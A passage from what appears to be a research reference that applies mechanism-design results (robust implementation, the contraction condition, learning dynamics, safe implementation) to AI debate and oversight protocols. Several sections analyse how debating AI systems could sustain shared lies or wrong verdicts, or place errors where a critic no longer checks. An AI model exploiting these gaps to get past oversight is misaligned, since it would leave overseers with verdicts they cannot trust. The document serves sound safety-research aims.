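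The buyer paid half the value he reported unless the seller challenged the report. If the seller challenged, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and received a test offer, priced at 75 if he had reported 70 or at 25 if he had reported 20. If he accepted the offer, the seller received that price and the fine. If he refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 25.

| Accuracy of the signals | Buyers with a high signal who reported "low" | Sellers with a high signal who challenged a low report |
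|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8% | 93.4% |
| 95% | 45.9% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 52.2% | 88.6% |

With exact signals, the later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged most lies and fewer than 5% of true reports. Buyers accepted the test offer more than 90% of the time after a lie, and always refused it after telling the truth. At these rates, by the reference's calculation, a buyer with a container worth 70 could expect about 32 from telling the truth and 23 from lying. Yet buyers with a high signal still lied in about a quarter of their reports in the last four rounds.

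A follow-up with 90 people measured what buyers expected. On average, they thought sellers would challenge a true high report 30.4% of the time and a lie 58.7% of the time. The actual rates were 9.1% and 85.0%. Under those average beliefs, telling the truth would be worth about 17 and lying about 37. Most buyers who told the truth believed that lying would pay better, so Aghion, Fehr and colleagues attribute much of the truth-telling to a preference for honesty. In each of the last ten rounds, 26.7% of buyers lied. These buyers never saw how sellers treated a true high report, so they had no chance to correct their fears of being challenged.

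A version in which sellers could not challenge high reports tested this explanation. Lying fell sharply when signals were exact but remained common when they could be wrong. In another treatment, signals that were right 99% of the time raised lying to about the same level as signals that were right 95% of the time. The theory predicts some lying once signals can be wrong, but at the challenge rates in the table, buyers would still have lost money by lying.

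Aghion, Fehr and colleagues deliberately made revenge expensive in their design. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied what happens when revenge matters and found that large fines led people to retaliate against justified challenges. They then modeled these retaliatory preferences and used the model to design a different mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling.

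Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report estimates from an earlier version of that work suggesting that, after a justified challenge, people would give up between $0.17 and $0.46 to destroy $1 of the seller's money. In the Melbourne experiment, refusing the test offer after a lie cost the buyer $0.60 for each $1 it took from the seller. In the example with a good worth 10 or 14, refusing costs the buyer only about $0.06 per $1, because the buyer loses 1 and the seller loses 17. Buyers with the estimated preferences would therefore refuse in that example, and a seller who expected this would not challenge the lie.

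The test offer also fails if the buyer and seller care enough about each other's payoffs. Suppose each gives the other's payoff weight κ, as copies of one AI model might. By this reference's calculation, if κ is above about 0.053, a buyer whose good is worth only 10 accepts the offer because the seller gains so much. The seller then profits from challenging true reports too. For any κ between that threshold and 1, the buyer always reports "high" in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

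### When one AI system challenges another

The test offer works because the buyer wants the good more when it is worth more, so his choice reveals whether he lied. Two debaters who want to win regardless of the truth have the same preferences whether the disputed claim is true or false, so a test offer can't reveal whether they lied, however many stages the designer adds. A debate therefore still needs a judge who can check the claim.

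A reliable check, where one exists, is a better way to settle a challenge than a test offer. Its verdict doesn't depend on what the challenged system would choose, so that system cannot deter a challenge by threatening to choose badly. The argument from completeness and soundness covers every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum debate and doesn't need subgame perfection. Doubts about the opponent's beliefs also matter less, because the honest strategy's guarantee holds whatever the opponent believes.

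A debater also risks less by objecting than the seller does by challenging. The mechanism has to fine the seller for a failed challenge, or she would challenge true reports as well. But the fine also makes her defer to a better-informed buyer. In a zero-sum debate, a debater that stays silent about its opponent's claim loses anyway, so it may as well object whenever the claim contradicts its own calculation.

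A developer might still charge a fee for failed objections to save the judge's time, and the seller's problem would then return. To use this report's own figures, suppose B earns 1 for a successful objection, loses 0.25 for a failed one, and gets 0 for silence. B should then object only if the chance that A is wrong is at least 20%. Suppose B's own calculation wrongly contradicts A on 1% of questions. If A lies on fewer than about one question in 400, most disagreements are B's own mistakes, and B does better by staying silent.

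Debate and the test offer both depend on positions that the players rarely or never reach in an honest equilibrium. A tells the truth only because B would object to a lie and the judge would uphold the objection. If A stops lying during training, B gets no more practice at finding lies, and the developer learns nothing new about how well the judge handles them. B could get worse at finding lies without any change in the verdicts until A began to lie again.

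A possible remedy comes from Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, which kept supplying the verifier with wrong solutions. A developer could have A defend planted false claims on a small share of questions, and record how often B objects and how often the judge rules correctly. With the fee above, planting false claims on slightly more than one question in 400 would be enough to keep objections worthwhile, provided B can find the errors and cannot tell planted claims from A's own. The test is informative only if the planted claims are as hard to refute as the lies A would choose.

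## What if the overseer does not know what the AI systems believe about each other?

In the last section, the seller's decision to challenge a low report depended on how much she trusted the buyer's signal, and the buyer's decision to lie depended on how much he expected her to trust it. To predict an equilibrium between players with private information, a designer has to know what they believe about each other, what they believe about those beliefs, and so on. An overseer will rarely know this much about what AI systems believe.

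Economists usually specify players' beliefs about each other by assuming a common prior, a single probability distribution over everyone's private information that the players and the designer all share. Each player learns its own part and updates by Bayes' rule, so the prior determines what each player believes about the others' information, about their beliefs, and so on. Bergemann and Morris's survey *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012) starts from an objection that Robert Wilson raised in 1987. Wilson thought game theory was deficient to the extent that it treats one player's probability estimates about another as common knowledge, and he expected progress to come from weakening such assumptions step by step.

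A designer's assumptions about what agents believe about each other can matter a great deal. In the standard model where each bidder knows its own valuation, first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average. The survey describes work by Fang and Morris in which each bidder also sees a noisy signal of its rival's valuation. The two auctions then no longer raise the same revenue, and neither always raises more.

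### Truth as an equilibrium under every belief

Let θᵢ now stand for player i's signal, meaning everything it privately knows that affects how much the outcomes are worth to anyone. The state θ is the list of all signals. A type space adds to the signals each player's beliefs about the others' signals, about their beliefs, and so on.

Robust partial implementation requires one mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium on every type space. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), showed that for a rule with one right outcome per state, this amounts to a condition without any probabilities in it:

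uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θ) for every player i, every state θ and every false report θᵢ′.

If the others report truthfully, a player that learned all their signals afterwards would not regret having told the truth. Economists call this ex post incentive compatibility. When each player's preferences depend only on its own signal, this condition makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. The equivalence can fail when a state has several acceptable outcomes, for example if the players' payments have to balance.

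Robust full implementation requires every equilibrium on every type space to give the right outcome. *Robust implementation in general mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2011) shows that a monotonicity condition strictly stronger than Maskin's is necessary and nearly sufficient for this.

No designer could check every type space one at a time, but there is a shortcut. For each signal, delete every message that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' signals and messages. Then repeat, allowing only beliefs in which the others send messages that have survived so far. The messages that are never deleted are called rationalizable. With bounded message sets, which exclude integer games, they are exactly the messages that players can send in some equilibrium on some type space. The argument has two halves:

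- In an equilibrium, each message is a best reply to a belief about the other messages in that equilibrium. None of them can be the first to go, so they all survive.
- Each surviving message is a best reply to some belief about surviving pairs of signals and messages. A theorist can construct a type space with one type for each such pair, which has that signal and holds the belief that justifies that message. Sending the assigned messages is then an equilibrium.

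A mechanism is therefore robust in the full sense only if all rationalizable messages lead to the right outcome.

### How misreports shrink, or fail to

The main example in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (2009), Bergemann and Morris concerns a public good. Suppose three towns are planning a flood barrier. Town i has a signal θᵢ between 0 and 1, and each unit of barrier is worth

θᵢ + γ × (the sum of the other towns' signals)

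to it. The number γ measures how much one town's information matters to another. A barrier of size x costs x²/2, so the best size is proportional to the sum of the signals. Leaving out a constant factor, the designer builds a barrier equal to the sum of the reports rᵢ and charges town i

γrᵢ × (the sum of the others' reports) + ½rᵢ².

A town that knew the others' signals and reports would then do best by reporting

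rᵢ = θᵢ + γ × Σⱼ(θⱼ − rⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other towns. If the others tell the truth, the last term is zero and the town tells the truth too, whatever γ is. Robust partial implementation therefore holds for every γ. But a town that expects the others to understate their signals will overstate its own to compensate.

No report can be wrong by more than 1 at the start. With n players, a town can therefore gain from misreporting by at most γ(n − 1) in the first round. Once every town knows this, the limit falls to γ(n − 1) times that amount, and it keeps shrinking by the same factor. For three towns the factor is 2γ:

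| Round of deletion | Largest possible misreport, γ = 0.3 | Largest possible misreport, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 1 |

With γ = 0.3, ten rounds leave 0.6% of the initial range, and only the truth survives in the end. With γ = 0.6, the factor is 1.2, so no round deletes anything, although truth-telling is still an equilibrium.

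The difference is whether a town can justify a lie by what it expects the others to report. With γ = 0.3, a town overstates by 0.48 only if it expects the others to understate by 0.8 on average. They would do that only if they expected overstatements of about 1.33, which the scale does not allow. With γ = 0.6, the town only has to expect understatements of 0.4, which are justified by expected overstatements of 0.33, and so on. The lies required at each step keep shrinking, so they always fit within the scale.

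Changing the mechanism does not help. Suppose γ = 0.6, and a town with signal 0 is certain the other two towns' signals are about 0.92, while a town with signal 1 is certain theirs are about 0.08. Both then value a unit of barrier at 1.1. Bergemann and Morris construct such beliefs for every signal in between, so a town's preferences no longer reveal anything about its signal. Extra messages cannot distinguish between players who want the same thing, just as they could not help with debaters who want to win whatever the truth is.

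These beliefs are extreme, because towns with different signals are certain of contradictory things. *The role of the common prior in robust implementation*, by Bergemann and Morris, shows that if the players' beliefs must come from a common prior, every equilibrium gives the right outcome for any γ between 0 and 1. The failure at γ = 0.6 therefore depends on beliefs that no common prior could produce.

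If γ is negative, a common prior is not enough. Let γ = −0.6, so a high signal in one town is bad news for the others. Suppose the designer still wants a barrier equal to the sum of the signals, although that is no longer the best size for the towns, and everyone knows that all three signals are 0.5. If two towns report 1, the formula gives the third a best report of 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.1, so it reports 1 as well. By this reference's own calculation, all three reporting 1 is an equilibrium, and the barrier is twice as large as it would be with honest reports.

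### The general contraction condition

Let hᵢ(θ) be the number through which the signals affect player i's preferences, such as the value of a unit of barrier. It must rise with i's own signal. Bergemann and Morris consider every way of assigning each signal a set of possible reports that includes the truth and, for some signals, also a lie. The contraction condition requires that, for each such assignment, some player i has a signal θᵢ and a possible false report θᵢ′ such that

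θᵢ − θᵢ′ and hᵢ(θ) − hᵢ(θ′) have the same sign,

whatever the others' signals are and whichever of their possible reports they send. A player who has understated its signal then knows that the reports as a whole make the outcome look less valuable to it than it really is, so it gains by moving its report towards the truth.

This condition and a strict version of ex post incentive compatibility together guarantee robust full implementation in the direct mechanism. Both are also necessary in any mechanism with bounded message sets, provided that each player's report can affect the outcome. If the signals combine linearly, the condition holds exactly when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of weights is below 1. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the absolute weight of player j's signal in player i's value, and the diagonal entries are zero. If the weights all equal γ, the largest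 eigenvalue for n players is γ(n − 1), so a group of ten needs γ below 1/9.

For two players, the eigenvalue is the square root of the product of the two weights. If player 1 gives player 2's signal a weight of 2 and player 2 gives player 1's signal a weight of 0.2, the eigenvalue is about 0.63 by the reference's calculation, and the condition holds. So one system can rely heavily on another, as long as the heavy reliance is not mutual.

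When the condition holds, small errors in optimization lead to only small misreports. Suppose each town's expected payoff is within e of the best it thinks it can get. Its report is then within √(2e) of its best reply, and by the calculation in this reference report, its misreport is at most √(2e) divided by 1 − γ(n − 1). With γ = 0.3 and e = 0.0002, that is 0.05. The mechanisms with many small fines fared worse, because the agents in them could keep telling a large shared lie even when e was small.

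### When everyone knows the state

Rationalizability is also useful in Maskin's setting, where the players know the state but may not predict each other's strategies correctly. In *Rationalizable implementation* (2011), Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux show that a strict form of Maskin monotonicity is necessary for every rationalizable message to give the right outcome. This form requires the whistle-blower to strictly lose from a challenge when the announced state is true. For rules that select a different outcome in every state, the condition is also sufficient if the right outcome is never the worst one for any player.

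Maskin's energy rule meets all of these conditions. Oil is nobody's last choice in state 1, gas is nobody's last choice in state 2, and Alice and Bob both have strict preferences. In a debate, by contrast, losing is usually the worst outcome for one side, although a designer could add an even lower reward. Xiong (2023) later studied the same problem and considers rationalizable implementation more helpful than Nash implementation for understanding robust mechanism design.

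### When partial implementation has to survive small changes in beliefs

A designer who finds full implementation too demanding might ask only that the good equilibrium survive if the model of the players' beliefs is slightly wrong. Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux call this continuous implementation. It requires a mechanism with an equilibrium that gives the right outcome in the designer's model and nearly the right outcome when the players' beliefs are close to the model's. They found that this more modest requirement is closely tied to full implementation in rationalizable strategies.

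Oury and Tercieux (2012) prove one direction in the supplement to *Continuous Implementation*. Suppose that in some finite mechanism every rationalizable message gives the right outcome. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris showed that when a player's beliefs are close enough to those in the model, all its rationalizable messages are also rationalizable in the model. They therefore still give the right outcome.

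The opposite direction, from continuous to full implementation, needs further assumptions, but the reference's own version of the two-answerer example illustrates the idea. As before, the judge picks the right answer with probability 0.7 when the systems disagree, and each system receives 0.5 if they agree. Suppose a level-0 system has a hidden bonus that makes the wrong answer best whatever the other does. A level-1 system has the ordinary rewards but is certain that the other is level 0. It expects 0.5 from giving the wrong answer and 0.4 from giving the right one, so it answers wrongly. A level-2 system is certain that the other is level 1, so it answers wrongly too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

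Two level-10 systems both answer wrongly in every equilibrium, even though neither has a hidden bonus, each knows that the other has none, each knows that the other knows this, and so on for nine levels of belief. At higher levels, the systems' beliefs get closer and closer to those in the original model, where the honest equilibrium exists, but their answers stay wrong.

If the reward for agreement is 0.3 instead, the level-1 system compares 0.3 with 0.4 and answers correctly, and so does every system above it. The mechanism that fully implements the truth still produces correct answers under these changes in beliefs, unlike the mechanism that only partially implements it.

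How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. A level-10 system is close to an ordinary one only if a mistake at the tenth level counts as small. Suppose instead that each system is at least 95% sure that the other has no bonus, at least 95% sure that the other is equally sure, and so on at every level. The honest equilibrium then still exists even with a reward of 0.5, because a system does better by giving the right answer whenever its opponent gives the right answer more than 10% of the time.

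### Using a little knowledge of beliefs

A designer often knows something about beliefs without knowing everything. Ollár and Penta (2017), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, use such limited knowledge to design payments that limit strategic externalities, the extent to which one player's report changes another's best report. If truth-telling is an equilibrium and these externalities are weak enough, truth-telling is the only equilibrium. Where the usual payments make the externalities too strong, the designer can use what it knows about beliefs to weaken them.

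The flood barrier shows how this can work, in a calculation made for this reference. Let γ = 0.6, and suppose the designer knows only that each town expects the others' signals to average 0.5, whatever its own signal is. The designer replaces the others' reports in the charge with their expected total, which is 1. Town i's best report becomes

θᵢ + 0.6 × (the expected sum of the others' signals − 1) = θᵢ.

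The other towns' reports no longer matter, so each town tells the truth even if it expects the others to lie. The designer does not need to know the rest of the distribution or the towns' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

The drawback is that the new charge relies on the towns expecting an average of 0.5. If they actually expect 0.6, each overstates its signal by 0.12, and truth-telling is not even an equilibrium. A compromise is to base half the charge on the others' reports and half on the expected total. The size of misreports is then multiplied by 0.6 instead of 1.2, so there is still only one equilibrium, and the same mistake about beliefs leads to an overstatement of less than 0.04.

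### Which oversight protocols depend on beliefs

A debater's winning strategy works whatever the opponent believes. But the earlier argument that all equilibria of such a debate are good relied on each debater predicting the other correctly, as players do in a Nash equilibrium. If predictions can be wrong, a debater may give up a safe strategy for one that it expects to do better.

In an example made up for this report, a claim is true and an honest A would win 60% of debates. A could instead use a more striking argument that contains a false step and wins unless B spots the error. If A thinks B spots it only 30% of the time, A expects to win 70% of debates and uses the false argument. If B in fact spots it 90% of the time, the judge rejects a true claim in 90% of debates. A system that trained against B could learn from its results that it had underestimated B, but one that meets a new opponent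 after deployment might not.

The problem does not arise when each system has a strictly dominant strategy, as in the game with two answerers and a reward of 0.3 for agreement. Holden and colleagues' mechanism for players with a taste for honesty is nearly as safe, since system 1 only has to believe that system 2 prefers to tell the truth when it gains nothing by lying. The chain of 22 deletions with small fines relies on far more levels of beliefs about beliefs.

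Peer scoring, which pays a system for predicting another's report, depends on beliefs even for partial implementation. In the Halloween game, the clown assumes that the children consider both types of house equally likely. A child who considers type B 80% likely and gets gummy bears thinks another child has M&M's with probability 0.5. By the reference's calculation, this child expects 0.49 from claiming M&M's and 0.45 from telling the truth, even if everyone else is honest. Bergemann and Morris's survey describes a related result by Zvika Neeman. Some well-known mechanisms infer players' valuations from their beliefs and use this to extract everything the players would pay. Neeman showed that these mechanisms fail when players with different valuations can hold the same beliefs.

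### How much do AI systems depend on each other's signals?

The contraction condition fails even for AI systems that simply want the right answer. Bergemann and Morris point out that when all players have exactly the same interests, γ is 1, so robust full implementation is impossible for any group of two or more, although truth-telling is always an equilibrium. Suppose two systems each have a signal of 0.5 and both want the sum of their reports to be right. If each expects the other to understate by 0.3, each reports 0.8 to compensate, and the total is 1.6 instead of 1.

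Bergemann and Morris also derive γ from a statistical model with two players. Each player cares about a quantity with a common part and a private part, and receives a signal equal to that quantity plus an independent error. If the common part, the private parts and the errors all have variance 1, γ is 0.2. Reducing the variance of the private parts to 0.1 raises γ to about 0.76. With no private part, the product of the two weights is 1 however accurate each signal is, so the condition fails. A factual question has no private part, because the truth is the same for every system.

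The model assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for systems trained on the same data. If the errors are correlated and the private parts have variance 0.1, γ falls from 0.76 to about 0.56 at a correlation of 0.5, to about 0.02 at 0.9, and to about −0.32 at perfect correlation. These figures come from this reference's own extension of the model. γ falls because the more two systems make the same mistakes, the less one can learn from the other. Strong similarity can therefore make the contraction condition easier to meet, while making it more likely that both systems are sincerely wrong.

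How often two systems give the same answer is thus a poor measure of the dependence that matters here. A better test would slightly change one system's own evidence, then show it a similar change in the other system's evidence, and compare how far its estimate moves in each case. The ratio of the two movements would estimate γ. AISI lists a more general version of the question as an open problem, asking what precise definition of independence between AI models would make protocols that rely on it work as intended.

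Shared training might also give the systems more accurate expectations of each other, which would have some of the benefits of a common prior. A designer could encourage this by having the systems reveal their information in stages, which Bergemann and Morris suggest can align players' beliefs. They have studied this in an auction with rising prices. If each system can also prove what it has found, the others no longer need to guess.

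These results all assume that the designer knows which messages and actions are available. AISI also asks how well safety mechanisms work when an AI system can take actions that nobody anticipated. It cites a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll that a contract paying the agent a fixed share of the output is optimal when the principal does not know what the agent can do. That result assumes that no available action can severely harm the principal, which AISI does not want to assume about AI systems.

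## Does full implementation still help when players learn instead of reasoning to equilibrium?

Training does not require AI systems to work out an equilibrium, but it may still lead them to one. If their behaviour settles because no system can gain by changing its own, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and under full implementation every such equilibrium gives the right outcome. But their behaviour may never settle, and outcomes may be bad during training.

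The flood barrier from the previous section illustrates this, in a calculation made for this reference. If γ = 0.6 and all three towns know that each signal is 0.5, honest reporting is the only equilibrium. Suppose that in each round the towns simultaneously switch to their best replies to the last round's reports. If they all start by overstating by 0.01, they next understate by 0.012, then overstate by 0.0144, and eventually alternate between all reporting 0 and all reporting 1. The barrier is then either 0 or 3 units when it should be 1.5. If each town instead moves only halfway towards its best reply, the shared error shrinks by 90% each round.

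The speed of learning matters as well. In the example with two answerers and a judge who is right 70% of the time, suppose both systems start by answering correctly 1% of the time and follow the replicator dynamics, a standard learning model in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. By this reference's calculation, they reach 99% after 23 units of time if agreement earns nothing, 36 if it earns 0.3, and 92 if it earns 0.39. All three rewards fully implement the truth, but a reward of 0.5 does not, and with it the systems learn to give wrong answers from a 1% start. From a 30% start, however, they reach 99% slightly sooner with a reward of 0.5 than with 0.3 (9.4 units against 10.2).

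### Learning to play Maskin's mechanism

Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, studied whether unsophisticated players could learn to play the mechanisms of implementation theory. In his model, a population of individuals fills each role, and at most one individual changes its message per period. It may switch to any message that does at least as well as its current one against the others' current messages, but not to a worse one. Play can therefore drift among equally good messages.

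Under this rule, play in Maskin's canonical mechanism reaches the right outcome with probability one and stays there, given three assumptions from Cabrales. First, for each false consensus, someone can gain by challenging it and would strictly lose by making the same challenge if the consensus were true. Second, the designer can punish any other lone dissenter without hurting the rest. Third, no player prefers another player's favourite outcome to the right one.

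The integer game, which Jackson criticised as a contest without an end, here helps learners escape from a shared lie. Once a whistle-blower has challenged the lie, others gain by abandoning it and naming high integers. In that contest players lose nothing by announcing the true state, so they drift towards it. When everyone agrees on the truth, anyone who dissents does strictly worse. Cabrales leaves open how long this takes, and admits that the result may be irrelevant if it takes very long.

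He also replaces the integer game with a punishment outcome that everyone likes less than any right outcome. The punishment applies whenever the players disagree, except after a valid challenge. This mechanism does not fully implement the rule, because it has bad equilibria in which the players disagree so much that no one can escape the punishment by changing only their own message. But changing their messages there doesn't make players worse off, so they drift until only one of them disagrees with the rest, and that player gains by joining the others. Under somewhat different conditions on preferences, learners again reach the right outcome and stay there. Full implementation is therefore not necessary for learners, provided that they drift away from the bad equilibria.

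Drift has the opposite effect in Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 mechanism, which implements rules exactly by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. When all the reports match, a player's report of its own preferences has no effect, so the report can drift and become false. A neighbour then copies the false report to avoid a fine for contradicting it, which makes the reference state false. Because the first player to depart from the reference state is fined, the players change their reports to match it, one slice at a time, until the designer applies the target rule to a false state.

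In the 1992 version, which allows a small probability of another outcome, each step back to the truth brings a strict gain. Learners that respond to every gain reach the intended outcome and stay there. But some of these gains shrink as the mechanism becomes more accurate. Cabrales shows that learners can drift away from the intended outcome if they sometimes also adopt slightly worse messages. In the published version of his article (1999), he describes the mechanism based on repeated deletion as "less stable".

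### When a dominant strategy is not enough

Even a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy can have a bad equilibrium. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other bid, so bidding what the good is worth to you is a dominant strategy. Suppose it is worth 10 to Alice and 6 to Bob, but Alice bids 0 and Bob bids 12. Bob wins and pays nothing. Alice could win only by paying 12 for a good worth 10 to her, so this is an equilibrium, even though the good goes to the bidder who values it less.

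Learners that change only for a strict gain would stay there forever. Learners that drift between equally good bids can escape, because Bob can lower his bid to 8 without losing anything, and Alice then gains by bidding 10. But they can also return, because from honest bids Bob can drift down to 0 and Alice to 1, after which Bob gains by jumping to 12.

*Secure Implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) introduced a stronger requirement. A mechanism securely implements a target rule f if, in every state, the players have dominant strategies that give the right outcome and every Nash equilibrium gives it too. When the mechanism asks players to report their preferences, the Nash condition means that if the players report θ′ in state θ and none would do better by switching alone to the truth, then f(θ′) must equal f(θ). The bids of 0 and 12 violate this condition, but the two answerers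 with a reward of 0.3 satisfy it because their honest strategy is strictly dominant.

Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2006) compared two mechanisms with dominant strategies in the laboratory. One had many Nash equilibria and the other had only one. People played their dominant strategies much more often in the mechanism with only one equilibrium. So a dominant honest strategy, which Li and colleagues claim their debate has, is more useful to a learner if there are no other equilibria.

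*Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Cabrales and Ponti, 2000) describes a subtler failure of weak dominance. The paper studies a mechanism by Tomas Sjöström in which all players report their own preferences and those of two neighbours. A player who contradicts what a neighbour reports about itself gets nothing. A player's report about itself affects its own payoff only when the other reports are inconsistent in every possible respect, and in that case honesty is better. Honesty about oneself is therefore weakly dominant, and once everyone is honest about themselves, honesty about the neighbours is strictly better.

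Cabrales and Ponti first assume monotonic learning, in which strategies with higher payoffs gain share faster and every strategy starts with a positive share. Play can then converge to equilibria in which everyone reports the same false preferences. Inconsistent reports lead to very bad outcomes, so players learn to avoid making them, which removes their only reason to report their own preferences honestly.

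Honesty may have little time to spread. Suppose, as an invented example, that inconsistent reports occur 10% of the time at first, that this rate halves every unit of time, and that honesty earns 2 more than dishonesty when they occur. Under replicator dynamics, a population that starts half honest would end up only about 57% honest.

Cabrales and Ponti show that if players instead always move towards their best reply, however small the gain, play converges to the truth from any start in which every message has a positive share. Reinforcement learning probably resembles the monotonic rule more closely, because small differences in reward produce small changes in behaviour. But Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give conditions under which a class of monotonic dynamics does select against such strategies, and apply these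 conditions to first-price auctions and price competition between two firms.

### Which rules can learners implement?

Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, study the limits of what any mechanism can achieve when players learn. In each period, every player may get a chance to switch to any message that does at least as well as its current one against the others' current messages. The mechanism succeeds if play can settle only on outcomes the rule prescribes and cannot cycle forever among others.

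Their necessary condition, quasimonotonicity, replaces Maskin's lower contour sets with sets of strictly worse outcomes. Write SLᵢ(a, θ) for the outcomes that player i likes strictly less than a in state θ. A target rule f is quasimonotonic if

f(θ) = a and SLᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ SLᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i together imply f(θ′) = a.

The proof resembles Maskin's. If play has settled on outcome a in state θ, any change by one player must lead to a again or to an outcome that player likes strictly less, since otherwise the player could drift away. If each of these less-liked outcomes is still strictly worse than a for the player who makes the change in state θ′, play can settle on a there too.

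With at least three players, quasimonotonicity is also sufficient if, for every right outcome, each player has some outcome it likes strictly less. The designer uses these worse outcomes to punish pointless dissent. Otherwise, players would lose nothing by such dissent, and play could drift away from equilibrium. Under the same two conditions, some mechanism implements the rule in strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who changes strategy alone does worse. Cabrales and Serrano cite a 2003 laboratory experiment in which a similar mechanism produced the desired outcome 80% of the time. Maskin's mechanism did substantially worse without such punishments.

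A 2007 version of the paper shows that more rules can be implemented if learners also make occasional mistakes and are less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more. Under further assumptions about preferences, a mechanism can then favour the right outcome in the long run even if the rule is not quasimonotonic. But this relies on knowing what kind of mistakes the learners make.

Debate has few strict equilibria, because the losing side is often indifferent between its strategies. Suppose that in the transcript debate A always puts its error in step 3. B can then forget how to find errors in step 7 without lowering its payoff. If it does, A drifts to putting its error in step 7 and wins until B relearns how to find it. In this example, constructed for this reference, learners keep returning to wrong verdicts even though every exact equilibrium gives the right verdict.

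### Mechanisms that make learning easier

A designer can also choose a mechanism in which learning is predictable. In a supermodular game, players' strategies have a natural order, and each player wants to choose a higher one when the others do. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that many kinds of adaptive learning lead players of such games into the range between the lowest and highest equilibria.

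Mathevet (2010), in *Supermodular mechanism design*, shows how to create such games when players value money the same way in every state. The designer can convert a mechanism that implements a rule into a supermodular one that still implements it, provided there is a limit on how strongly higher reports by some players make others want to lower theirs. Bad equilibria may remain, so Mathevet also gives conditions for minimizing the range of equilibria and for leaving only one. Taneva and Mathevet, in *Finite Supermodular Design with Interdependent Valuations*, extend the approach to players whose information affects how much others value the outcome.

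The flood barrier can illustrate the conversion, again in this reference's own calculation. With γ = 0.6, a town lowers its report when the others raise theirs. Suppose the designer knows that each town expects the other two signals to add up to 1, and pays town i an extra

λrᵢ × (the sum of the others' reports − 1).

The town's best report becomes

θᵢ + (λ − 0.6) × (the expected sum of the others' reports − 1).

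Honesty is still an equilibrium. With λ = 0.8, each town now raises its report when the others raise theirs, and if all the towns revise their reports at once, a shared overstatement of 0.1 falls to 0.04 and then to 0.016. With λ = 1.2, the game is still supermodular, but the same overstatement grows to 0.12. To get a supermodular game with a single equilibrium, the designer has to choose λ between 0.6 and 1.1. As before, the scheme fails if the designer is wrong about what the towns expect.

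### Acceptable outcomes away from equilibrium

Systems that are still learning are mostly out of equilibrium, so a designer may care what happens when they deviate from it. In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) add a set A(θ) of acceptable outcomes for each state θ, including the one the rule selects. A mechanism safely implements a rule if it fully implements the rule and the outcome stays acceptable whenever up to k players deviate from an equilibrium.

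For a rule f with one right outcome per state, Gavan and Penta's main condition, comonotonicity, has two parts. Suppose that when the state changes from θ to θ′, f(θ) does not fall in anyone's ranking relative to the acceptable outcomes A(θ). Then f(θ′) must equal f(θ), and every outcome in A(θ) must also be in A(θ′). The first part is necessary for safe implementation in Nash equilibrium. The second is also necessary if the designer has made the acceptable sets as small as possible. With at least three players and a stronger version of no veto power, comonotonicity is sufficient for any k below half the number of players.

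In Maskin's energy example, a designer who removes the consensus on oil by letting Alice ask for nuclear power has to accept that she might ask for it by mistake in state 1. If nuclear power is unacceptable in that state, the designer can let her ask for coal instead, which she likes less than oil in state 1 but more than oil in state 2. If coal is unacceptable too, neither Alice nor Bob can be the whistle-blower, but Carol can, because she prefers oil to gas in state 1 and gas to oil in state 2.

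If only the right outcome is acceptable in even one state, no challenge can change the outcome there, and the target rule must give the same outcome in every state. Perfect safety is therefore impossible for rules that vary with the state. Gavan and Penta also show that some weaker safety requirements are impossible to meet under any solution concept when the players' possible preferences are varied enough, or when the rule selects every feasible outcome in some state. But in many economic settings, a designer can implement any monotonic rule while keeping the results of deviations as close to the right outcome as desired.

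This impossibility result applies if the developer can never accept the verdict "safe" for unsafe code, and the outcome is only a verdict that depends only on what the systems say. If the outcome also includes rewards, the developer can accept the right verdict with any fines, so it can still punish the systems. A judge who can check claims also changes the problem. The transcript debate is safe against any deviation by A as long as B is honest, but it is not safe if B stops objecting.

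### Debaters that learn from their results

A useful measure for learners in a debate is regret, which is how much less reward a player earns on average than it would have earned with the best fixed strategy, given what its opponents did. Chen, Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, treat debate as a repeated game and study when players can efficiently keep regret low. They give conditions under which play converges to a correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because it allows players' strategies to depend on a shared signal.

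By this report's own derivation, low regret bounds how often A wins in debates with completeness c and soundness s. If the claims are true, A could have won at least a fraction c of the debates by always being honest, whatever B did, so if its regret is at most r, it wins at least c − r on average. If the claims are false and B's regret is at most r, A wins at most s + r on average. These bounds hold even if the debaters' strategies never settle. In the example where B forgets how to find errors, the judge may sometimes be wrong, but only rarely if B relearns quickly.

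The same reasoning applies to Li and colleagues' debate with a limit on sensitivity. When ρ = 4 and d = 3, A answers at most a fraction 128r of questions incorrectly over all of training. The reasoning does not apply to prover-estimator debate, because there may be no single estimator that works against a prover that keeps changing.

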